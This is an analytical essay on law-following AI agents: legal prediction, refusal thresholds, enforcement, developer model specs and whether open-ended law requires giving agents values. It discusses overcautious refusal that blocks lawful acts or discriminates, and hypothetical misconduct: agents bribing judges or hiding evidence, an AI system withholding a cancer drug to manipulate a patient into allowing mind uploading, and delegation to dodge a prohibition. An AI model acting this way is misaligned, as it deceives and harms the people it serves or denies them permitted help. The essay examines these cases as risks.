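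The agent could instead predict how the government's own lawyers would interpret the law. The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and usually leaves this to the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents to refuse an order that rests on such an interpretation. But an agent that simply deferred to the president's lawyers would let the officials it was supposed to restrain decide what the law means.

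A capable agent might also influence the ruling it is predicting. If an act counts as legal whenever a court would approve it, an agent that can bribe the judge can make almost anything legal. O'Keefe and colleagues would not let an agent predict an outcome by assuming that it could bribe or threaten judges and jurors, hide evidence, lie under oath, or persuade the president to grant a pardon.

They compare the problem to one that federal judges already face. A federal court often has to apply state law, for example when people from different states sue each other. If the state's decisions don't settle the question, the federal judge predicts how the state's highest court would rule. This is called an "Erie guess", after a 1938 Supreme Court case. The judge can consider that court's past decisions and reasoning, but it would plainly be wrong to predict that a company will win because the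 swing justice is easily bribed, an example they take from the law professor Stephen Sachs. An agent could likewise leave such facts out of its predictions.

Lawful influence is harder to exclude. Suppose a company with excellent lawyers would win 70% of cases against a customer who has no lawyer, but only 40% if she had an equally good one. The 40% figure seems the better guide to what the company owes her, because being unable to afford a lawyer doesn't suggest that she is wrong. But past judgments reflect such imbalances, so an agent trained to predict actual outcomes will tend to predict 70% unless its developer corrects for this.

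Which court the agent predicts also matters. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single trial judge whose ruling changes how every law-following agent interprets a statute. Even an honest judge's unusual legal philosophy would then have enormous effects, and people would have strong reasons to pressure the judge. Agents could instead predict the highest court, as federal judges do with state law. This would reduce the problem but make agents slower to respond to good new decisions by lower courts.

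### Safe harbors, lawyers and refusal

Where a safe harbor exists, staying inside it gives the most certainty. But no safe harbor covers the batteries, and an agent that treated everything outside safe harbors as unlawful would give up much lawful and useful conduct.

An agent can ask a human lawyer, who is answerable for bad advice. O'Keefe and colleagues think that agents should sometimes do this, but that asking about every legal question would make them far less efficient. If a lawyer spent 15 minutes on each of the shoe shop's 200 weekly claims, at £200 an hour, the advice would cost £10,000 a week, which is more than the £8,000 the shoes are worth at £40 a pair. The shop would do better to ask a more general question once, such as how many months an everyday shoe should last, and have the agent apply the answer. This turns the standard into a private rule, which will be wrong for some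 shoes.

A lawyer's answer is also only a prediction, and it may be biased, because a shop that pays for the advice can keep looking until it finds a lawyer who approves of its plan.

In the battery case, refusing does the customer little harm, because she can log in herself. Even so, the agent should refuse only the doubtful step. It could still compare prices on other sites and give her a list.

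In other cases refusing is dangerous or illegal. A gym may breach its duty of care if it leaves its steps icy while its agent delays over a legal question. In the workshop report's example of autonomous weapons, too permissive an approach harms civilians, but mistakenly refusing to attack a lawful target could endanger the soldiers who depend on the weapon. The report also describes how refusals might discriminate. An agent could learn that men commit more violent crimes than women, and then refuse a man's request it would have accepted from a woman.

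### Setting a threshold

A developer can combine these policies by having the agent estimate the chance that an act is illegal and refuse when the chance is too high. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 acts. It gives 900 of them a 1% chance of being illegal, 80 a 20% chance and 20 a 60% chance. If the estimates are right and the agent performs all 1,000 acts, it should expect 9 violations from the first group, 16 from the second and 12 from the third, or 37 in all.

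| Policy | Expected violations | Expected lawful acts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything | 37 | 0 |
| Refuse above 50% | 25 | 8 |
| Refuse above 5% | 9 | 72 |
| Refuse above 50%, and send the middle 80 to a lawyer who is always right | 9 | 8 |
| The same, with a lawyer who is wrong one time in ten | 10.6 | 14.4 |

Refusing every act with more than a 5% chance of being illegal stops 28 illegal acts and 72 lawful ones. Refusing only those above 50% stops 12 illegal acts and 8 lawful ones. Asking the perfect lawyer about the 80 acts between the two thresholds stops the same 28 illegal acts as the 5% rule, but only 8 lawful ones. At $300 a question, the lawyer costs $24,000, or $375 for each of the 64 additional lawful acts allowed compared with the 5% rule. That might be cheap for property deals but would be absurdly expensive for batteries.

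Lowering the threshold from 50% to 5% prevents 16 violations and blocks 64 lawful acts. That is an improvement only if a violation is more than four times as bad as a blocked lawful act. Let *p* be the chance that an act is illegal, *V* the harm of a violation and *L* the loss from blocking a lawful act. The agent should refuse when *p* × *V* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, which puts the threshold at *L* ÷ (*V* + *L*). A 50% threshold is therefore right if the two are equally bad, and a 5% threshold is right if a violation is 19 times as bad.

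Whoever chooses the threshold is making a judgment about harms, even if they think of it as a technical setting. The right ratio is surely lower for an unlawful debt-collection call than for an unlawful prescription, so using one threshold for all laws would be a mistake. Blocked acts mostly annoy the principal, who is paying for the agent, while violations often hurt somebody else. A developer that competes for customers therefore has a commercial reason to set the threshold too high.

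The calculation also depends on how well the agent estimates the chance that an act is illegal. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, about one in five of the acts it gives a 20% chance of being illegal really are. If the 900 apparently safe acts actually had a 4% chance each, they would produce 36 violations instead of 9, and neither threshold would stop any of them. Developers will struggle to find such errors, because courts rule on very few acts, and those acts are not typical. And if rewording a question can reverse a model's legal conclusion, as it did in some of the experiments on legal interpretation, it can presumably also move the agent's estimate across a threshold.

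The 900 acts might all be the same act, such as adding a $5 fee to 900 bills. They would then all be legal or all be illegal, so the agent would face a 99% chance of no violations and a 1% chance of 900. The expected number of violations is still 9, but asking a lawyer one question about the fee could prevent all 9 expected violations, whereas each question about the middle group prevents only 0.2. A developer whose agent repeats a small legal risk thousands of times should probably get advice about it before asking about rarer acts that look much more doubtful.

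### Perfect enforcement

A threshold helps when it is unclear what the law requires. But sometimes the requirement is clear and hardly anyone wants people to follow it to the letter. O'Keefe and colleagues do not demand perfect obedience from agents. They compare automatic compliance to perfect enforcement, in which the state detects and punishes every violation, and note that people tend to resent such enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws.

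Lawmakers may not want strict enforcement, as with speed limits written on the assumption that police would be lenient. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt, who observed in 1985 that officials adopt overly broad rules because such rules are easy to draft and administer. The workshop report gives the example of the GDPR, the European privacy law. If automated monitoring of every website replaced selective enforcement, provisions that regulators rarely use would suddenly matter, including where legislators never meant to apply them so aggressively.

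Tim Wu's "Tolerated Use" (2008) discusses copyright infringement that owners know about and tolerate, such as much of what fans post about their favorite films. An agent that refused to upload a fan's drawing would protect nobody. But owners who tolerate ten thousand drawings by fans may object to ten million by agents, so past tolerance is an uncertain guide to what they would accept from agents.

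In the fan's case, the person whose rights are at stake has chosen not to complain, but nobody has consented when a factory breaks a pollution limit because the regulator has too few inspectors. An agent that could ignore any rarely enforced law would help people break the law wherever enforcement was weak. Tolerance therefore seems a reasonable excuse only when it comes from the people the law protects or from officials who have openly decided to allow the conduct.

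O'Keefe and colleagues also think that legal systems need some disobedience to develop, and they cite Bart Custers's "The Right to Break the Law?" (2023), which argues that perfect enforcement impedes that development. A person who believes a law is unconstitutional may break it openly to get a ruling, and courts would have fewer chances to reconsider old laws if nobody ever did. This is a good argument for leaving people room to disobey, but a weaker one for letting agents disobey on their own initiative, since a person can decide to bring a test case and accept the consequences. It gets stronger if people come to depend on agents for so much that they can hardly break a law without one.

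### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents that describe how their models should behave. The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, presented in *Introducing the Model Spec*, had a rule, "Comply with applicable laws", and a note that legality can depend on where the developer and the user are.

OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. The values combine fixed limits with judgment. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises minimising harm as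 respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences, and says that care includes following social and professional norms.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) reviews the changes from the previous version. The absolute prohibitions stayed the same. OpenAI's description of its highest level of instructions, which users and developers cannot override, now puts more emphasis on avoiding "violating applicable laws". A model must also not get around a prohibition by delegating the task, so a shopping agent that isn't allowed to log in could not have another agent log in for it. These instructions make obeying the law a high priority, but a model cannot tell from the phrase "violating applicable laws" whether a 20% chance of a violation is too much.

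OpenAI has been wary of letting models settle such questions by their own view of what is good for society. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one for its models to pursue independently. Otherwise, OpenAI reasoned, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Anthropic relies more openly on judgment. It calls *Claude's Constitution* the "final authority" on its vision for its Claude models, though the document covers only the general-access ones. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a legal scholar, observes that many parts of the document offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, but that it also ranks priorities and includes some hard constraints. The January 2026 text lists the rule of law among many considerations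 for Claude to weigh. Anthropic also wants Claude's conscience to act as a backstop in case the letter of the law permits something catastrophic.

Anthropic gives fairly definite instructions about how to refuse. In a passage quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, it says that Claude need not explain why it is declining a task but should be open that it is declining, like a "transparent conscientious objector". An agent that decided not to log in to the battery shop would have to tell the customer so, and could not pretend that the site was down.

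KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new Model Spec is that many of its added examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. For unsettled law, an example like the batteries would be more useful, because competent lawyers disagree about it and the developer still has to say what it wants the agent to do.

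## Whether open-ended law requires giving an agent values

The objection from open-ended law combines four claims:

1. Much of the law that matters consists of standards.
2. Applying a standard takes evaluative judgment.
3. An agent that makes evaluative judgments must have been given values.
4. Choosing those values is the task that intent alignment was meant to avoid.

If all four are true, law-following AI still requires value loading, so its defenders have less reason to prefer it to value alignment.

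Suppose a company that owns 10,000 flats has an AI agent decide how much of each departing tenant's deposit to return. In many places, a landlord may charge for damage but not for ordinary wear and tear, and nobody has defined ordinary wear for every kind of floor and wall. A law-following agent should refuse an instruction to keep money that belongs to a tenant, so it has to know when the money belongs to the tenant.

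### Following only the clear laws

The first premise holds for much of regulation and a good part of criminal law. But designers can choose which laws an agent must follow. An agent that obeyed only the settled core of criminal law, such as the bans on murder and extortion, would seldom have to decide what is reasonable, and it would still refuse many of the acts that make AI henchmen dangerous.

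O'Keefe relied on this freedom when he defended his 2022 forum post, *Law-Following AI 1*. A commenter had objected that legislators write laws for the technology of their time, so an agent building a spacecraft might follow fire regulations meant for houses, far from any oxygen. O'Keefe answered that he was proposing obedience to "some defined set" of rules, and that the commenter would have to show that the set worth following was too small to matter. The commenter replied that an agent that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously a good idea in all circumstances. That may be true of an agent that cares about people in general, but not of one that cares only about what its principal wants, since some principals want to extort money. A short list of clear prohibitions would therefore be useful.

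But a short list leaves many people unprotected. If the list omits the law on deposits, the company's agent will keep any deposit the company tells it to. For the roofing company, leaving out a single general duty would have removed half the protection from serious injury.

Choosing the list also involves values. O'Keefe accepted in the same exchange that the question of which laws to include "could be answered ethically or legally". A developer who includes theft but omits deposits has decided that only some losses matter enough to restrain the principal. So a designer can make the first premise false for a particular agent only by making a value choice before the agent starts work.

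### Reporting a judgment without sharing it

O'Keefe and colleagues expect law-following agents to reason about ethics descriptively, much as a travel writer can report which gestures are rude in a country without finding them rude. Suppose a tenant with two children moves out after five years, and the carpet by the front door is flat and grey. Landlords and tenants have argued about thousands of such carpets, so the agent can report that courts would treat this one as ordinary wear, and it needs no opinion about what the tenant deserves.

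This suits people who want little from alignment beyond obedience. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, Boaz Barak argues that alignment is about "robust reasonable compliance" and not about loving humanity. An agent could comply with the law on rental deposits without caring about tenants.

New cases are harder. Suppose the wheels of another tenant's household robot wore two grooves into an oak floor. No court has considered such grooves, and too few tenants have owned such robots for there to be a custom. The agent could compare the grooves to the marks an office chair leaves, which are probably ordinary wear, or to the scratches from dragging a piano, which probably aren't. The better comparison depends on why the law excuses ordinary wear, and on whether keeping a robot is an ordinary part of living in a flat.

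The agent could still predict what people would decide if asked. Suppose it handles 500 departures. In 450, the dispute resembles old ones, and in 40 it is new but nearly everyone would agree on the answer after hearing the facts. In the last 10, people would split evenly or would change their answer with the wording of the question. The agent can apply the standard in the first 490 cases by reporting or predicting other people's judgments. In the other 10, it could accurately report only that opinion is divided, but it would still have to return some amount of money. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise this possibility when they say an agent may find the law "genuinely indeterminate" and not merely hard to discern.

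The 2022 commenters discussed a more extreme case, mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer). One of them imagined that an agent might classify uploading as murder and refuse, or as a medical procedure and spend years at medical school first. It might also find no law on the subject and upload anyone it liked, or regard itself as equipment and persuade a doctor to press the button. The commenter wanted the decision to come from humans who had considered it seriously, or from "an AI's view of our best interests", rather than from the accidental phrasing of an old statute.

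O'Keefe replied with the procedure he had sketched in the post. The agent refuses clearly illegal acts and goes ahead with clearly legal ones. If it is unsure, it gives all the relevant facts to a legal adviser called the Counselor, which could be a human lawyer or another AI system. The agent then weighs the legal consequences the Counselor expects against the benefit to its principal. Nobody has deliberated about uploading, so the uncertainty would count against uploading. If the principal still wanted to go ahead, they could try to change the law or ask a court for a declaratory judgment, which settles what the law requires before anybody acts.

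Doing nothing until the law is clear is a good answer for mind uploading, which isn't urgent. It is less helpful for the grooves in the floor, because the company already has the tenant's deposit and keeps it while the agent waits.

Another commenter asked O'Keefe whether, if the Counselor counts as part of the AI, "aren't you back to square one?" He said no. The Counselor was shorthand for working out how the law "might fairly apply" to an act, and the point of the proposal was to motivate the agent to find out. He was right that wanting to obey the law is different from knowing what it requires, but applying the law "fairly" takes the judgment that critics were asking about. The Counselor can find out what other people consider fair in the 490 cases, but in the remaining 10 it has the same problem as the agent.

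The second premise is therefore true of standards but only partly true of agents. Applying a standard requires someone to make a value judgment, but in familiar cases other people have already made it.

### Where the values come from

Even if an agent has to evaluate some cases itself, its developer may not have to supply the values it uses. The agent can draw on statutes, court judgments and the way people ordinarily argue about fairness, all of which are public.

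Hernandez Delgado thinks that this concedes the objection. She argues that a system able to distinguish the letter of the law from its spirit must already have interpretive abilities "grounded in moral or social reasoning". Perhaps it must, but it could have those abilities without being committed to the values it interprets, just as a kind novelist can work out what a cruel character would do next. Her conclusion that following the law's spirit amounts to value alignment needs a further step, from understanding moral reasons to acting on them for their own sake. She argues more convincingly that relying on the law's spirit brings back the disagreement that law was supposed to avoid, because people dispute what laws are for.

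Public sources also don't determine which method an agent should use to interpret them. Suppose a housing statute lets landlords keep $200 of the deposit if a tenant paints the walls without permission. One tenant paints her white bedroom green without asking, then paints it white again before she leaves, so well that nobody can tell. A textualist agent handling deposits for a rental company would keep the $200 because she painted the walls, while a purposivist agent would return it if the statute's purpose was to pay for repainting. If 300 of the company's tenants do this each year, the choice of method determines whether the company or its tenants get $60,000 a year.

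In a footnote to *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe noted that values such as fairness, predictability and consistency guide the law's own rules of interpretation. These values are public too, but they can conflict, as when predictability favors keeping the $200 and fairness to this tenant favors returning it.

A developer could avoid choosing a method by having the agent copy the mix of methods local courts use. This is probably the best reply defenders of law-following AI have, because it leaves the choice to judges. It works less well where judges on the same court disagree about method, as they often do.

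The developer also has to decide whose law and whose opinions count. Kolt and colleagues list several locations that might determine which country's law an agent should follow, including those of its operations, its servers, its developer, its user and the people it affects. If the servers' location decided this, a developer could change the law its agent followed by renting computers in another country. Courts have principles for choosing between legal systems, and for a flat they usually apply the law of the place where it stands. The choice is less obvious for an agent that gives financial advice across borders.

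O'Keefe's Counselor raises a similar problem. It would predict the result of an imaginary dispute in which everybody knows the facts and nobody considers details irrelevant to the substance, such as procedural ones. Suppose a tenant with a good claim would lose only because she filed it a week late. Before the Counselor can make its prediction, someone has to decide whether the deadline is an irrelevant detail or a protection that lets landlords stop worrying about old claims.

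Setting a fixed limit on what an agent may do can also require a value judgment. One commenter thought an agent should never consider an illegal action, just as a chess program never considers an illegal move, and gave the example of a ban on any action with "a 1-in-a-million (or whatever) chance" of killing someone. An agent that arranged ten million deliveries, each just within that limit, could be expected to cause about ten deaths. With a limit of one in a billion, it might not be able to send a van at all. Whoever chooses between those limits has to decide how much risk to strangers a delivery is worth.

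These choices are still different from writing moral views into an agent. A company that tells its staff abroad to follow local custom is acting on its values, but it isn't teaching them its own manners. Likewise, a developer that tells an agent to predict how a state's highest court would rule can't pick the result in each case and may dislike many of the results. But if it tells the agent to give tenants the benefit of the doubt, it has chosen which side to favor. This distinction depends on the developer choosing its sources honestly. A developer could instead try several courts and methods of interpretation, see how each would divide the deposits, and keep whichever one favored its customers.

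### Principals give open-ended instructions too

Intent alignment raises questions of value, contrary to the assumption behind the fourth premise, because principals often use words like "reasonable" in their instructions. If the company tells its agent to redecorate an empty flat tastefully at a sensible price, the agent has to decide what is tasteful and sensible.

*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) uses a hypothetical to show how badly even careful instructions can go wrong. A woman asks an AI adviser to invest her savings for retirement. The adviser is first told to maximise her expected wealth, so it takes enormous risks. Its designers then tell it to maximise the probability that she will have a comfortable minimum, and it makes her rich on paper with investments that nobody could sell quickly without destroying their value. She wanted to be able to pay for things in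 retirement, and neither instruction fully conveyed that.

No list of instructions could cover every situation, so Nay proposes using legal standards to fill the gaps. The woman could tell the adviser to act as her fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to put her interests first. Courts have applied that duty in many disputes, which Nay thinks gives it context that computer code and plain language lack. It should help the agent follow the spirit of her request in situations she never considered. On this view, open-ended law makes it easier to specify what an agent should do.

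Nay also tested whether models understood the duty, using questions he built from American court opinions. A model from OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 answered 27% correctly, worse than guessing, while the company's latest model in January 2023 answered 78% correctly. Those models are long out of date, and the scores are mainly useful as early evidence that models understood the standard better as their general ability improved. The test also covered only a model's ability to recognise disloyalty, not whether it would be loyal itself.

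Nay's argument is good but limited, because a fiduciary duty mostly requires what the principal already wants and so helps the adviser serve the woman better. The objection from open-ended law concerns duties to other people, which may require the agent to serve its principal less well. Nay also gives an example of that problem, in which an adviser bets against shares that would fall after a plane crash and then causes the crash. Loyalty to the client would not be enough to rule that out, though the ban on murder would do so without any standard. A duty of reasonable care towards strangers would rule out many less dramatic harms, but the agent couldn't learn what that duty requires by studying what the client wants.

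Open-ended instructions and open-ended law also differ in who can correct the agent. If the agent chooses an ugly wallpaper, the company can tell it to choose another. The agent can also ask first, and Kolt and colleagues note that agency law sometimes requires a human agent to do so. But the agent can't let the company decide whether the grooves in the floor are ordinary wear, because the company would gain from the answer. Open-ended instructions are fairly safe because the principal can overrule the agent, but a law-following agent must refuse to be overruled when the principal wants to break the law.

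Asking the principal isn't always safe either. One commenter imagined a patient who tells an AI system to cure his cancer. The system knows of an effective drug but would rather upload his mind, which its rules forbid. It tells him about uploading but not the drug, so he changes the rules to allow it. He isn't really in control of that decision, because the system chose what he knew. Intent alignment is supposed to prevent this, but the example shows that a principal's control depends on the agent being honest about the alternatives.

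Courts and legislatures can correct a law-following agent. In a passage that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that humans must remain part of the decision-making process, because the law is legitimate only when its interpreters are democratically appointed or open to democratic criticism. The public can therefore correct the agent, much as its principal can. But a company can do this with a message, while a tenant may have to sue, and most tenants won't sue over $100.

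An agent could also leave part of the judgment to its principal, letting the company choose among reasonable answers and refusing only those that no reasonable court would accept. English courts treat public authorities in roughly this way under the *Wednesbury* test. The agent would need a view about what is reasonable, but not about which reasonable answer is best. But the company would always choose the answer that suited it. Suppose any deduction for the grooves from nothing to $120 is reasonable, and courts would deduct $50 on average. A company that always deducted $120 would gain $70 more per dispute than it would in court, or $70,000 over 1,000 disputes, at its tenants' expense.

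### How much of the task returns

The answer depends on what "values" means. In the broadest sense, a value is anything that leads an agent to choose one action over another. Any agent that makes evaluative judgments has values in that sense, even if it only chooses wallpaper, so the third premise is true. But intent alignment never avoided the task of giving an agent values of this kind, so the fourth premise is false and law-following does not reintroduce that task.

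"Values" can also mean commitments that the principal cannot override. A law-following agent needs at least one such commitment, to obey the law. Getting a system to act on a commitment like this is half of value loading, and building an agent to follow the law still requires solving all of that half. But this would be true even if every law were as precise as a speed limit, so open-ended law isn't the cause.

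The other half of value loading is choosing the content of the commitments. Here law-following falls between intent alignment and value alignment.

| Question | Intent alignment | Law-following AI | Value alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the constraints on the principal? | Nobody | Legislatures and courts | Usually the developer |
| Who selects which ones the agent must obey? | Nobody | The developer, unless a legislature does | Usually the developer |
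| Who settles how they apply in a new case? | Nobody | The agent at first, then possibly a court | The agent at first, then possibly the developer |

So the developer still has to select laws, a method of interpretation and sources of opinion, and decide what the agent should do when those sources give no answer. A legislature could make some of these decisions instead, and the developer could publish the rest. Making them involves much less than writing a moral code, though they may matter most in the disputes that people care about most.

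One of the 2022 critics thought the real question was whether laws are a better format than a mathematical goal for encoding what people want. On that view, law-following is a kind of value loading in which the law supplies most of the text. O'Keefe largely accepted the question and replied that people have been putting their values into law for a very long time. The critic answered that if people haven't managed to do it well in 10,000 years, they shouldn't plan on doing it in the next ten. But an imperfect text backed by courts can still be better than starting from nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues add that if the law prevented most serious harms, developers could safely offer agents with a wider variety of other values.

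In the narrowest sense, values are moral convictions that the agent holds as its own. Open-ended law creates very little need to give an agent values in this sense, unless Dworkin was right that finding the law in hard cases requires moral judgment. An agent can follow settled law and predict most new decisions without such convictions. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule out agents that reason morally for themselves, but their proposal doesn't depend on them.

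The agent doesn't need moral convictions even to handle the 10 deposits on which opinion is divided. The developer could have it return half of the disputed amount and tell the tenant how to challenge the decision. That rule is crude, and the developer makes a value judgment in choosing it. But tenants could read it, and a court or legislature could replace it.
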